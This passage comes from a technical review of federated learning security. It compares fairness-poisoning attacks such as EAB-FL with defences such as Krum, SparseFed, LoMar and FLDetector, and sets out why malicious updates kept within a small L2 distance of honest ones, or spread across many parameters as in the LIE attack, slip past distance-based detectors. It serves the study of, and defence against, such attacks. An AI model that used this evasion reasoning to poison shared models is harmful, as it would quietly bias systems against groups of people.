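The FEMNIST experiments used 300 clients, 84 of them malicious. (The caption of one results table gives 28, which seems to be the percentage rather than the number.) FLDetector detected every malicious client, but its false positive rate ranged from 0 to 0.20 depending on the attack and the aggregation rule. At a rate of 0.20, the server permanently removes about 43 of the 216 honest clients. In *STAR-FL*, a later defence, Tabassum and Wu (2026) criticize FLDetector and similar filters for often discarding honest updates.

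Under an attack designed to lower overall accuracy, a model trained with the median rule alone reached 14.3% accuracy. When FLDetector removed the clients it had flagged and training restarted, accuracy rose to 63.2%, close to the 64.4% that the median rule reached without an attack. The recovery was nearly complete because, after the restart, the final model never received updates from the removed clients.

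Overall accuracy can't reveal the cost of removing honest clients who hold most of the data about a small group, though.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant, FLD-Norm, that scores clients by the length of their updates alone and makes no prediction. FLDetector usually did better, so the prediction helps. But FLD-Norm won in a few settings, which suggests that some attacks could be detected from the size of their updates. In the one-parameter example, a score based on length would miss the reversed client. At $w = 0$ the honest and reversed clients both send updates of length 1, while the biased client's has length 1.2, so only the biased client would stand out. Biased clients don't always send the longest update, though, since one pulling the model toward 0.8 would send the shortest of the three.

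### Attackers who know the prediction

A malicious client receives the shared model in every round, so it can track how the model changes and make roughly the same prediction as the server. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive attack, in which malicious clients try to achieve their original aim while keeping their updates close to the server's predictions.

They found that FLDetector remained effective, but they tested only one attack, on CIFAR-10, with the median as the aggregation rule. The result also has little bearing on fairness attacks. Some attackers have to do less damage to be more predictable, but the biased client in the one-parameter example is already as predictable as an honest one, so it doesn't face that trade-off.

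FLDetector did worse in later tests. In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues used a stronger adaptive attack that left most malicious clients undetected in most settings. They consider FLDetector unsuitable where clients take part only occasionally. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often couldn't identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed this to non-i.i.d. data.

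Some defenses still use consistency over time as a signal. In STAR-FL, the server keeps a moving average of each client's updates, weighted toward recent ones, and measures the angle between this average and the client's latest update. This is much simpler than estimating a Hessian. As printed, the formula includes the latest update in the average, which makes every client look somewhat more consistent than it is. The server removes a client only if a second test, which compares clients within the round, also flags it.

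The attackers in Tabassum and Wu's experiments poisoned their data only in every third round. This schedule is meant to make an attack harder to notice, but it also creates inconsistency that a test over time can find. By the same inference, an attacker who poisoned every round in the same way would be harder for this part of the defence to detect. With one parameter, even the client that reverses every gradient would pass the test, because its updates always point in the same direction until the model reaches 1.

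## What happened when a fairness attack met the four rules?

Earlier tests of Krum, SparseFed, LoMar and FLDetector used attacks meant to lower accuracy, change chosen labels or plant a backdoor. Those tests didn't measure fairness, and a rule that does well against such attacks may still let a model become less fair. Meerza and Liu measured this by running all four rules against their fairness attack, EAB-FL.

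### What the server would see

EAB-FL keeps each malicious client's poisoned update close to the honest update that client would have sent, by penalising the L2 distance between the two. The penalty doesn't set a fixed limit on that distance, and Meerza and Liu don't report how large it was in their experiments.

The two updates differ mainly in parameters that matter little for the main task, at least for the favoured group. The model therefore stays accurate for that group while it gets worse for the other. The clients' data is genuine, so checking it would reveal nothing wrong. A server that tested each client's model for accuracy, without group labels, would probably find nothing wrong either.

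The damage also persists after the attack stops. Honest training hardly changes parameters that matter little for the main task, so honest clients are slow to undo the attacker's changes to them. Meerza and Liu tested this with a single-round attack, and the gap stayed wide long afterwards. But every client in that round was malicious, which left no honest updates for any aggregation rule to use, so the test is evidence of how long the damage lasts but not of how easily an attacker can cause it.

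Like every client, a malicious client has access to the shared model, but it can't see the aggregation rule or the other clients' updates, and malicious clients don't collude. The attack is therefore not tuned to any of the four rules, and an attacker who knew the rule or controlled several cooperating clients could do at least as well.

### The effect on FedAvg

The main experiments used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Meerza and Liu divided the training photographs among 100 clients, about 30 of which took part in each of 400 rounds. The task was to tell whether the person in a photograph is smiling, and the two groups were men and women. The proportion of men and women varied widely between clients. They also tested the attack on Adult and on UTK Faces, another set of photographs, with white and non-white people as the groups.

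| Dataset | Equal opportunity gap, no attack | Gap with EAB-FL | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy with EAB-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.23 | 0.41 | 91% | 88% |
| Adult | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 80% |
| UTK Faces | 0.24 | 0.38 | 87% | 84% |

EAB-FL cut accuracy by three points on each dataset. A server's operator would notice a drop from 91% to 88% only if they knew what accuracy to expect, though Kasyap and colleagues call EAB-FL's accuracy losses noticeable. Two older fairness attacks, which Meerza and Liu adapted from centralised training, were weaker and easier to notice. They widened the CelebA gap only to 0.24 and 0.25, and cut accuracy to 81% and 85%. A stronger setting of EAB-FL widened the gap to 0.47 but cut accuracy to 76%, which would make the attack easier to notice.

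The demographic parity gap on CelebA rose from 0.21 to 0.43. Meerza and Liu's formula compares one group with everyone, so if the groups were equal in size, a gap of 0.43 would mean a difference of 0.86 between them. A model with 88% accuracy could reach that only if one group smiled at least 62 percentage points more often than the other. So 0.43 is more likely to be the difference between the two groups, which is how Meerza and Liu interpret a similar figure in their text.

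It isn't clear how many malicious clients produced these results. The results table lists a malicious share of 0.1 for CelebA, but in the text the gap reaches that same value of 0.41 when the share rises from 0 to 0.3. With 30 clients in a round, a share of 0.1 means an average of three malicious clients, and 0.3 means nine. Another table, which compares EAB-FL with attacks on accuracy, lists a CelebA gap of 0.45 and an accuracy of 83%, with no explanation of what changed.

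The attack doesn't depend on a very uneven mix of groups. Meerza and Liu also divided CelebA so that clients had nearly the same mix, and the gap under EAB-FL was 0.35. They conclude that non-i.i.d. data is easier to attack, but they don't report the gap without an attack for the even split. One of the weaker attacks produced a gap of 0.16 on that split. If the gap without an attack was no larger, EAB-FL added at least 0.19, about as much as the 0.18 it added on uneven data.

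### The four rules on CelebA

Meerza and Liu plot the equal opportunity gap and accuracy in two charts covering rounds 100 to 300. Each chart has one curve for training with no defence and one for each of the four rules. Accuracy stayed high in all five cases. The text gives only approximate gaps for SparseFed and Krum, and none for LoMar or FLDetector.

Under SparseFed, the gap exceeded 0.35. Meerza and Liu describe SparseFed as a norm-bounded defence and say that EAB-FL can bypass it. An update close to an honest one is unlikely to have a much larger norm, so clipping would have little effect on it. But EAB-FL acts through parameters that honest clients barely change, so many of its changes ought to fall outside the top $k$ that SparseFed keeps.

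They may have reached the model later through the server's memory, as Q's small push does in the seven-client case, or the test may have left out this step. Meerza and Liu write in their supplement that SparseFed discards parameters that exceed an L2 threshold. This is almost the reverse of Panda and colleagues' design, which holds back the smallest coordinates.

Krum sometimes rejected the poisoned updates, which Meerza and Liu attribute to its ability to detect aberrant models, but the gap stayed above 0.3 in most cases. Rejecting them only sometimes is surprisingly weak for a rule that uses one update per round. If three of 30 clients are malicious, a server that picks an update at random avoids all three in 90% of rounds. Krum may therefore have preferred the poisoned updates to honest ones, although the word "sometimes" is too vague to be sure. Krum has to do better than chance to be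 useful here, because a random choice would give the malicious clients a tenth of the total influence over many rounds, the same as under FedAvg.

LoMar and FLDetector failed to detect the attack. Meerza and Liu class both as methods based on model similarity, and explain that the poisoned updates closely resemble honest ones because the attack constrains their L2 distance. This explanation fits LoMar well.

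FLDetector may also have missed the attack because its prediction starts from the client's update in the previous round, and only 30% of clients took part in each CelebA round. If the server picked them at random, a given client took part in both of two consecutive rounds only 9% of the time. Meerza and Liu don't explain how they made predictions for clients that had not taken part in the previous round. Khan and colleagues pointed out this weakness, and it might have made FLDetector miss a much cruder attack in this experiment too. Meerza and Liu don't report running such an attack against the four rules, which would have shown whether the defences worked at all.

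### How much did the attack add under each rule?

Answering this would require the gap that each rule produces without an attack. Meerza and Liu compare Krum's result with "scenarios without attacks", but the chart has no attack-free curve for any of the four rules. The nearest substitute is FedAvg's 0.23.

Suppose Krum's gap under attack was 0.31. If its attack-free gap was also 0.23, Krum cut the attack's effect from 0.18 to 0.08, which is a useful defence. But Krum relies on a single client's update in each round, and with such uneven data its gap could have been 0.30 without any attacker, so the attack would have had almost no effect. Krum's attack-free gap could also have been 0.15, and then the attack would have roughly doubled it.

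Meerza and Liu also give no rejection rates or false positive rates. They say that LoMar and FLDetector failed to detect EAB-FL, which could mean that the server flagged nobody or that it flagged honest clients as often as malicious ones. The second case would be worse, because the model would also lose honest clients' data.

Meerza and Liu also don't report the defences' settings, including the number of malicious clients that Krum assumed, SparseFed's clipping limit and $k$, LoMar's number of neighbours and threshold, and the length of FLDetector's history. Each of these can determine whether a defence works. The paper also doesn't state the share of malicious clients in this test or how much the results varied between runs.

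The experiment shows that the gap under SparseFed, and usually under Krum, stayed well above the 0.23 gap in an unattacked FedAvg model. It is much weaker evidence about which of the four rules works best against a fairness attack.

### A second fairness attack, with baselines

Kasyap and colleagues tested their own fairness attack on five tabular datasets, usually with ten clients and 50 rounds, and averaged ten runs. The rules they tested included FedAvg, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. They also measured each rule without an attack. SparseFed, LoMar and FLDetector do not appear in their tables.

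On Adult, with the data divided at random, the demographic parity gap changed as follows.

| Rule | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 | 0.384 | 0.390 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 |

With one malicious client, Krum looks like the best defence in the table by final gap, which was smaller than FedAvg's. But Krum's gap rose by 0.116, compared with 0.072 for FedAvg, which has no defence.

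Krum's attack-free result is probably an anomaly. Its accuracy was only 0.670, the lowest of the five rules. Kasyap and colleagues also tested EAB-FL and DYN-OPT, an attack on overall accuracy. Across all three attacks, Krum's accuracy ranged from 0.717 to 0.727 and its gap from 0.379 to 0.408. An attack meant to lower accuracy is unlikely to have raised it by nearly six points. It seems more likely that Krum trained poorly in the attack-free runs and that the weaker model happened to have a smaller gap.

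In that case, most of the rise of 0.116 had little to do with the attack. This would also fit Kasyap and colleagues' remark that Krum doesn't select the model produced by their attack. (A malicious update can still affect which honest update Krum selects, as Q does in the seven-client case, but that wouldn't explain the higher accuracy.)

The results for the other rules are clearer. The next table shows how much the gap rose when two of the ten clients were malicious. The Law dataset covers law students, Default covers credit card holders, and Bank covers bank customers. KDD is probably a set of census records, not the network data from the LoMar experiments.

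| Dataset | FedAvg | Krum | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| Law | 0.074 | −0.002 | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| Default | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Bank | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| KDD | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.015 |

Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all reduced the rise on every dataset. Multi-Krum did especially well, keeping the rise to 28% to 42% of FedAvg's. The server probably dropped the malicious updates fairly often, though Kasyap and colleagues report no rejection rates either.

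With one malicious client, the results are less consistent. On Default, for example, the gap rose by 0.037 under Multi-Krum and by only 0.021 under FedAvg. These differences are small, and without a measure of variation between runs, it's hard to know which are real.

Trivedi and colleagues write that standard Byzantine defences cannot detect a model that stays accurate while treating groups unfairly. This claim seems too strong, because Multi-Krum limited the attack here even though it measures only distance.

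That protection disappeared in a harder setting, in which Kasyap and colleagues divided Adult among the clients by attribute. With one malicious client, the gap was 0.591 under FedAvg and 0.371 under Multi-Krum. With two, the gap was between 0.946 and 0.987 under all five rules, so the model gave nearly everyone in one group a positive prediction and nearly everyone in the other a negative one. Krum's original analysis would allow three malicious clients out of ten, so two was within its limit. The attack wasn't stealthy, though, because accuracy dropped to about 0.5.

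### Reading the 2025 figures

Some of the accuracy figures in Kasyap and colleagues' tables are lower than a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Without an attack, FedAvg scored 70.8% on Adult, where always answering "no" is right 75% of the time. It also scored below a constant answer on Default, Bank and KDD. Kasyap and colleagues may have reported balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, or their models may have been poor. Meerza and Liu's model reached 83% on Adult.

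Kasyap and colleagues also calculate percentages unusually, dividing each increase by the gap after the attack instead of the gap before it. A rise from 0.371 to 0.443 is about 19% of the original gap, but they report 16.25%. Their headline result, an increase in bias of up to 90%, comes from a fairness-aware rule on KDD whose gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010. The usual calculation gives 900%, but the gap grew by less than one percentage point. Trivedi and colleagues repeat the 90% figure without the underlying gaps, which makes the effect sound much larger than it was.

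### EAB-FL in another team's hands

Kasyap and colleagues tested EAB-FL, providing a useful check on the original results, and found that the attack had little effect. With one malicious client out of ten, the demographic parity gap on Adult under FedAvg was 0.371, the same as without an attack. The gap rose by 0.002 to 0.027 under Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

Meerza and Liu had found a rise from 0.27 to 0.44 on the same dataset. Their test had 40 clients, 20% of them malicious instead of 10%, and a much less even mix of groups. These differences would explain a smaller effect, but perhaps not the lack of any effect when the server used no defence. Kasyap and colleagues may have implemented EAB-FL differently, or the attack may work only under certain conditions. They were also comparing it with their own attack, which outperformed it under every rule they tested. Their result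 is a reason not to treat a gap of 0.41 as typical of EAB-FL, though it doesn't refute the CelebA experiment.

### Louder attacks on fairness

Krum can be very effective against a fairness attack that isn't designed to keep its updates close to honest ones. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) tested an attack in which one client sends an update large enough to replace the shared model with its own. In a test with ten clients on the Adult census data, the attacker tried to make the model less accurate for women. Without a defence, the accuracy gap between men and women grew by 53 percentage points. It shrank by 1.7 points under Krum and grew by 1.8 points under the trimmed mean.

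The same two rules did less well on CIFAR-10, where the attacker favoured two of the ten classes. They limited the growth in the difference to about 6 points, compared with 85 without a defence, but overall accuracy still fell from about 92% to about 64%. A third defence, a weak form of differential privacy, failed on both CIFAR-10 and a next-word prediction task with Reddit text. It combines clipping with random noise, so its failure is some evidence that clipping alone wouldn't stop such an attack.

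*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler attack, in which malicious clients swap the recorded group of everyone in their data. It used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting reoffending, and 20% of clients were malicious. With non-i.i.d. data, the equal opportunity gap under FedAvg rose from 0.152 without the attack to 0.409 with it. Under the median, it fell from 0.194 to 0.139. The attack is unlikely to have made the model fairer, so chance alone may move these gaps by several hundredths. The gap without the attack was also higher under the median than under FedAvg, so FedAvg's baseline can't be used for another rule.

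The same paper disregards fairness results on COMPAS from models with less than 60% accuracy, because a model that guesses can look perfectly fair. That sensible reasoning also casts doubt on Meerza and Liu's comparison of EAB-FL with five attacks that target accuracy. Those attacks left the CelebA model 49% to 55% accurate on a yes-or-no task, so their smaller gaps, between 0.24 and 0.32, may partly reflect guessing.

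In *PFAttack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) also aimed to replace the shared model, but their attack still made the model less fair under Krum, the trimmed mean and a version of the median. They report these results only in a chart. They argue that the malicious model differs only slightly from the shared model it replaces, so its update isn't unusual enough for these rules to filter out, even when scaled up somewhat.

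## Why can a harmful update pass a test of L2 distance?

Gao and colleagues' attack relies on an update with a small L2 norm, while EAB-FL relies on one that is a small L2 distance from an honest update. Researchers describe both as L2 constraints, but an update can satisfy either one without the other.

### Two meanings of an L2 constraint

Let $\Delta$ be the update that a malicious client would send if it trained honestly, and $\Delta'$ the one it sends. Clipping limits the norm $\lVert\Delta'\rVert_2$, whereas EAB-FL penalises the distance $\lVert\Delta'-\Delta\rVert_2$.

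In the seven-client case, suppose a client reverses h1 and sends (−1.0, −0.2). This update has the same norm as h1, 1.02, so clipping at 1.25 doesn't change it. But it is 2.04 away from h1 and pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Clipping updates to a maximum length $L$ loosely limits the distance between them, since two vectors no longer than $L$ are at most $2L$ apart. For a share $p$ of malicious clients, Panda and colleagues bound the change in the average by $pL$, which is correct if those clients would otherwise send nothing. If they would otherwise train honestly, the change can be as large as $2pL$. Trivedi and colleagues prove a similar bound for one client, whose clipped update can move the shared model by at most its aggregation weight times the clipping limit. Under either bound, the attacker could use all of the allowed movement to widen the gap between groups.

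Meerza and Liu use both meanings in one paragraph. When they call SparseFed "norm-bounded", they mean the length of an update, but "constrained by the L2 norm" refers to a penalty in the attacker's own objective:

$$\min_{\theta_p}\; A(\theta_p) \;+\; \gamma \sum_j r_j\,(\Delta\theta_j)^2 \;+\; \rho\,\lVert \theta_p - \theta_b \rVert_2$$

Here $\theta_b$ is the client's model after honest training and $\theta_p$ is the poisoned model. Both start from the same shared model, so the distance between them equals the distance between the two updates. $A$ is the loss on a subset of the client's data about the favoured group. The attacker selects this subset because training on it makes the model worse for the other group. $\Delta\theta_j$ is the change the poisoning makes to parameter $j$, and $r_j$ is that parameter's relevance to the main task. The attacker chooses the weights $\gamma$ and $\rho$.

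The last term isn't squared, so its slope is $\rho$ however small the distance is. If the slope of $A$ at the honest model is below $\rho$, a small move away from that model raises the penalty more than it raises $A$, and the client does best to send its honest update. If the slope is above $\rho$, the client moves away from the honest model, and the formula sets no limit on how far.

The server can't measure this distance, because it never receives the honest update.

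### How much can each measurement change?

Suppose a malicious client sends $\Delta' = \Delta + e$ instead of its honest update $\Delta$, with $\lVert e\rVert_2 \le \delta$, and the other clients' updates stay the same. The triangle inequality then limits how strongly each rule can respond to the change.

If an attacker moves one client's update by an L2 distance of $\delta$, the update's norm grows by at most $\delta$. Clipping never moves two vectors further apart, so with $n$ clients, SparseFed's average changes by at most $\delta/n$ before the server selects the top $k$ coordinates.

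Krum's score adds up the squared distances to $m = n - f - 2$ neighbours. If the $m$ difference vectors are joined into one long vector, its length is the square root of the score. The shift adds $e$ to each of the $m$ parts, which adds at most $\sqrt{m}\,\delta$ to the total length:

$$\sqrt{s'} \;\le\; \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{m}\,\delta$$

This holds even if the client's nearest neighbours change, because Krum would replace a neighbour only with a closer one. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ shows that the root-mean-square distance to the neighbours grows by at most $\delta$.

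FLDetector predicts a client's update by adding an expected change to the client's previous update. If the client shifts its previous update by $e_{t-1}$ and its current one by $e_t$, and this doesn't change the Hessian estimate, the difference between prediction and update changes by $e_{t-1} - e_t$. When each shift has L2 norm at most $\delta$, the prediction error grows by at most $2\delta$, and it doesn't grow if the client makes the same shift in both rounds.

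Each term in LoMar's density formula has the form $\exp(-\text{distance}/2h)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. Shifting a client's update by $\delta$ changes such a term by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/2h)$. The client's score divides its neighbours' densities, which may include terms for this client, by its own density. If all the neighbour sets stay the same, the ratio for one label therefore changes by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/h)$.

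LoMar multiplies the ratios for all $R$ labels, so a shift that affects every label can change the overall score by a factor of up to $\exp(\sqrt{R}\,\delta/h)$. When $\delta = h$, this limit rises from 2.7 for one label to about 24 for ten. However, the multiplication also amplifies differences between honest updates.

To compare these limits with honest variation, suppose the seventh client's honest update would have been h1 = (1.0, 0.2), but the client sends Q = (1.0, 0.3). Then $\delta = 0.1$.

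| Measurement | Largest possible increase | Increase for Q | Honest clients' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.81 to 1.20 |
| Square root of Krum's score | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| LoMar's score ($h = 0.1$) | factor of 2.7 | factor of 1.2 | 0.87 to 1.30 |

One of the client's three nearest neighbours changes in the LoMar calculation, so the limit of 2.7 doesn't strictly apply there. In each row, Q changes the value by less than the gap between the highest and lowest honest values. A threshold strict enough to catch Q would also catch honest clients. The same applies whenever $\delta$ is small compared with the variation among honest clients.

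### A million coordinates

Malicious clients can do harm with shifts that are small in L2 distance if those shifts share a direction. The shifts then add up in the average, while the differences between honest updates point in many directions and mostly cancel.

If a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary independently on each one with a standard deviation of 0.001, an honest update lies about $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$ from the honest mean. Two honest updates lie about 1.414 apart.

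Suppose a malicious client adds a vector of length 0.2 to its honest update. The distance from its update to an honest client's update becomes $\sqrt{2 + 0.04} = 1.428$, an increase of 1%. But honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.001 along any single direction, so the added vector moves the update 200 standard deviations in the direction the client chose.

If 30 of 100 clients make the same shift, the average moves by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The honest noise in the average along that direction is $0.001/\sqrt{100} = 0.0001$, so the attack moves the average 600 times as far as the noise does. Over 100 rounds, the attack would add up to 6 if nothing counteracted it, and the noise to only about 0.001.

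A server could detect this particular attack by measuring distances precisely. With a million independent coordinates, the distances between honest updates vary by only about 0.07%, so a 1% increase is 14 standard deviations. The attacker would have to use a smaller shift. A shift of 0.03 increases the distance by 0.02%, about a third of a standard deviation, too little to notice in any one distance. Thirty clients using that shift would still move the average by 0.009, which is 90 times the honest noise.

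The example also depends on the malicious clients choosing the same direction. If each of them shifted by 0.2 in a random direction, the average would move by only about 0.011, almost none of it in the harmful direction. In EAB-FL the malicious clients don't collude, but they start from the same shared model and target the same group, so their shifts probably overlap partly. Meerza and Liu don't report how much.

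### Origins of the argument

El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that L2 distance can't distinguish a small disagreement on every coordinate from a large one on a single coordinate. The change an attacker can hide in one coordinate therefore grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

The attacker starts from the honest mean rather than from one client's honest update. In the million-parameter example, each honest update is at a distance of 1 from the mean. The attacker can add a vector of length 1 to the mean and still be 1.414 from each honest update, which is as far as the honest updates are from one another. If the attacker puts the whole vector into one parameter, that parameter is off by 1,000 standard deviations.

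El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a rule called Bulyan to prevent this. With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, the server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter separately, it averages only the $n - 4f$ values closest to the median. This second step would discard a value that is off by 1,000 standard deviations. However, Bulyan tolerates at most $(n-3)/4$ malicious clients, while Krum tolerates almost half.

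Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) introduced the LIE attack in *A Little Is Enough*. It evaded Bulyan by spreading the change over many parameters, and later defeated LoMar on FEMNIST. The malicious clients estimate the honest mean and standard deviation of each parameter from their own data, and all send the mean plus $z$ standard deviations. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, only two honest clients need more extreme values for the malicious value to become the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate that $z = 1.75$ achieves this with high probability.

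In the million-parameter example, $z = 1$ also produces a vector of length 1, but each parameter is off by only one standard deviation. Baruch and colleagues found that a change of this size was sometimes enough to control training. With 20% malicious clients, their attack cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. They assumed i.i.d. data and normally distributed parameters, which should make honest updates easiest to recognise.

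If the thirty clients put the whole shift of 0.2 on one parameter, the coordinate-wise median moves by about 0.0006, a hundredth as far as the mean. If they spread the shift evenly across all parameters, each parameter changes by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the median moves by 0.06 in total, as far as the mean does.

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) describes Krum, the coordinate-wise median and similar rules as unsuitable for large modern models, and aggregation with high-dimensional robust mean estimators as progress. These estimators typically look for directions in which the updates vary more than expected. Thirty clients whose updates share a shift create such a direction, even when each update's distance from the others looks normal.

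### Real updates are less regular

Coordinates aren't independent in a real network. Suppose that nearly all the variation among honest updates lies in 1,000 directions, with the same total spread as before. Distances between honest updates then vary by about 2.2%, so the 1% increase caused by a shift of 0.2 no longer stands out. If the attacker's direction is one of the 1,000, the shift is only about six standard deviations along it, because honest updates vary more there. The attack still moves the average 19 times as far as the noise does, compared with 600 times in the independent case.

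If the attacker's direction lies outside those 1,000, honest clients' updates hardly vary along it. The shift is just as hard to detect from the total L2 distance, but a server could easily detect it by examining that direction. EAB-FL may be closer to this case, since it tends to alter parameters that honest training barely changes.

Norms also vary because real clients differ in how much data they have and how far they train. Trivedi and colleagues set a clipping limit at the 90th percentile of honest norms in a trial run without an attacker. In later runs, that limit clipped between 9% and 31% of honest updates, depending on the aggregation rule. If honest norms vary that much between runs, a 1% change in one client's norm is poor evidence of an attack.

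The limits on the four rules' reactions don't apply to a test of direction. In the independent example, if two updates contain the same shift of 0.2, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.04 after the honest mean is subtracted from each. For two honest updates, it is typically within 0.001 of zero. With a shift of 0.03, the cosine is only 0.0009, so a single pair would be weak evidence, but a test that pooled many pairs could still detect the pattern. Non-i.i.d. data makes such a test less reliable, because the updates of honest clients with similar data also deviate from the mean in similar directions.

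### Closeness limits the damage

Staying within a small L2 distance $\delta$ limits the damage an attacker can do. Let $M$ be a smooth measure of the gap between groups and $a$ the malicious clients' share of the total weight. Under FedAvg, one round can increase the gap by at most about $a\,\delta\,\lVert\nabla M\rVert_2$, so halving $\delta$ halves this bound.

The attacker can try to make up for this by attacking for longer, but honest training may undo some of the shift. In a simple model, let $x_t$ be the shift that has built up in the shared model by round $t$, and suppose honest training removes a fraction $c$ of it each round:

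$$x_{t+1} = (1-c)\,x_t + a\delta$$

The shift then levels off at $a\delta/c$. With $a\delta = 0.06$, it reaches 0.6 if honest training removes 10% per round, and 6 if it removes 1%. The attacker can therefore produce the same shift with a much smaller $\delta$ in parameters that honest clients seldom correct. EAB-FL searches for such parameters, which makes its damage last longer and lets its updates stay closer to honest ones.

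*FLDetector* shows a similar trade-off in an experiment with an adaptive attack, although the malicious updates stay close to the server's predictions instead of honest updates. The server detected fewer malicious clients, but the attack also did less damage.

Meerza and Liu observed that the gap stopped growing in proportion to the malicious share once that share passed 0.3 on CelebA and 0.4 on Adult. They attribute this to the constraint on the malicious updates. EAB-FL's soft penalty might explain it. As the shared model becomes more biased, the attacker's loss $A$ has less room to fall and its slope decreases. Once the slope is below $\rho$, a malicious client does best to send its honest update. A fixed limit $\delta$ wouldn't have this effect, because in the simple model the final shift keeps growing in proportion to $a$.

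## How do the rules cope with honest clients that are unusual or rarely seen?

Honest clients' updates vary, which can let attackers hide among them and also leaves some honest updates far from the rest. A client with unusual data, such as a hospital whose patients mostly belong to a minority group, may send an update that a rule treats as an attack.

### A helpful update that scores like a poisoned one

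Suppose the seventh client in the seven-client case is honest and has data mostly about group B, for which the model works less well. Training on this data lowers the gap coordinate, so the client sends U = (0.7, −0.8). FedAvg then returns (0.96, −0.1), which narrows the gap between the groups.

Krum gives U a score of 2.60, nearly eight times the next highest, and outputs h3, (1.1, 0.0), which leaves the gap unchanged. Multi-Krum with $m = 6$ drops only U and returns (1.0, 0.017), so the gap grows slightly. Under LoMar, the server also drops U, because U scores about 15 and no other client scores above 1.3.

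If a malicious client sent (0.7, 0.8) instead, Krum would give it a score of 2.49, making it look slightly less suspicious than U. Yet that update has the same length as U and moves the gap coordinate by just as much in the harmful direction. Krum and LoMar measure only how far an update is from the others, and U is far away because its client has data that the others lack.

SparseFed keeps U and doesn't clip it, because its length of 1.06 is under the clipping limit. The server applies the accuracy coordinate to the model and stores −0.1 in its memory. If the clients send the same updates every round, the stored amount reaches the model in round 10. In a real model, changes that appear in only a few clients' updates may still be in the memory when training ends, so SparseFed can leave part of an unusual client's update out of the model without rejecting the client.

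Honest clients can also be mistaken for backdoor attackers, who make the model give certain inputs a label of their choice. If that label is "cat", an honest client with mostly cat pictures can look malicious because it makes the model more likely to answer "cat" for any input. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, the server scored clients after training on CIFAR-10 by how far their updates had pushed one attacked input towards the attackers' label. It caught all the malicious clients but also flagged 11% to 13% of the honest ones. The false alarms disappeared when the server also scored clients on a random input, because honest clients with mostly cat pictures push that input towards "cat" too.

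### Six honest clients

Rance and Svoboda built a test that makes the harm from a false rejection easy to measure. A small network learns the logical OR of two bits from six clients, all honest. Only the sixth client's data contains the input (0, 1), whose correct answer is 1, and it makes up half of that client's examples.

Without a defence, the model answers every input correctly. Krum and the trimmed mean both treat the sixth client's update as an outlier, and the model then gets only 50% of that client's examples right, but still 100% of the other five clients'. Accuracy on all the data is 92%, because the input it now gets wrong makes up only a twelfth of the data. Tracking only overall accuracy would therefore show an 8-point drop but not the 50-point drop for one client.

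Rance and Svoboda argue that no defence based only on spotting unusual updates can avoid this. If the correct answer to (0, 1) were 0, the sixth client's update would be harmful, but the server would receive exactly the same vector. A rule that keeps the update in the original task must therefore also keep it when it is harmful.

It also matters whether a rule keeps rejecting the same honest clients, because those rejections don't average out across clients. In a CIFAR-10 test with ten clients, Rance and Svoboda divided the data at random, but Krum still ranked some honest clients below others round after round.

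The effect was much smaller on real data than in the six-client test. On the Adult census data, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by a median of 0.53 percentage points under Krum and 1.95 under the trimmed mean. With three runs per setting, the 0.53-point increase could easily be chance. The gap grew by 51.72 points under a weak form of differential privacy, but that model was only 75.66% accurate without an attack. That is about what it would score by always answering "no", so it had probably learned very little.

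Rance and Svoboda describe a dilemma in which a robust rule may introduce unfairness, but a server without one is open to attacks on fairness. Using a robust rule seems the better choice on the census data, where Krum stopped their attack and added little unfairness. However, the clients there had i.i.d. data, which is the easy case for Krum.

### Krum on uneven data

Krum does far worse when clients' data differ greatly from one another. In SparseFed's large CIFAR-10 simulation, without attackers, a model trained with Krum reached 10% test accuracy, compared with 90% for a model trained with no defence. A model that gives every image the same label would also score 10%. Each client held five images from a single class, so whichever update Krum chose pushed the model towards that client's class.

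Krum also excludes most clients in a system this large. It selects one update per round, so over 2,400 rounds at least 76% of the 10,000 clients cannot have influenced the model, even if their data was ordinary.

Accuracy also drops in less extreme settings. In LoMar's MNIST tests, the accuracy of a version of Krum similar to Multi-Krum fell from 61.2% to 15.5% as the clients' data became more imbalanced, while LoMar's fell less. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Krum with 100 clients and moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data. With no attackers, Krum reached 65% accuracy, compared with 85% for FedAvg.

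The broadest comparison is the *SoK* benchmark, in which Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They included Krum and Multi-Krum but not SparseFed, LoMar or FLDetector. The tested defence most similar to SparseFed was norm clipping without the top-$k$ step.

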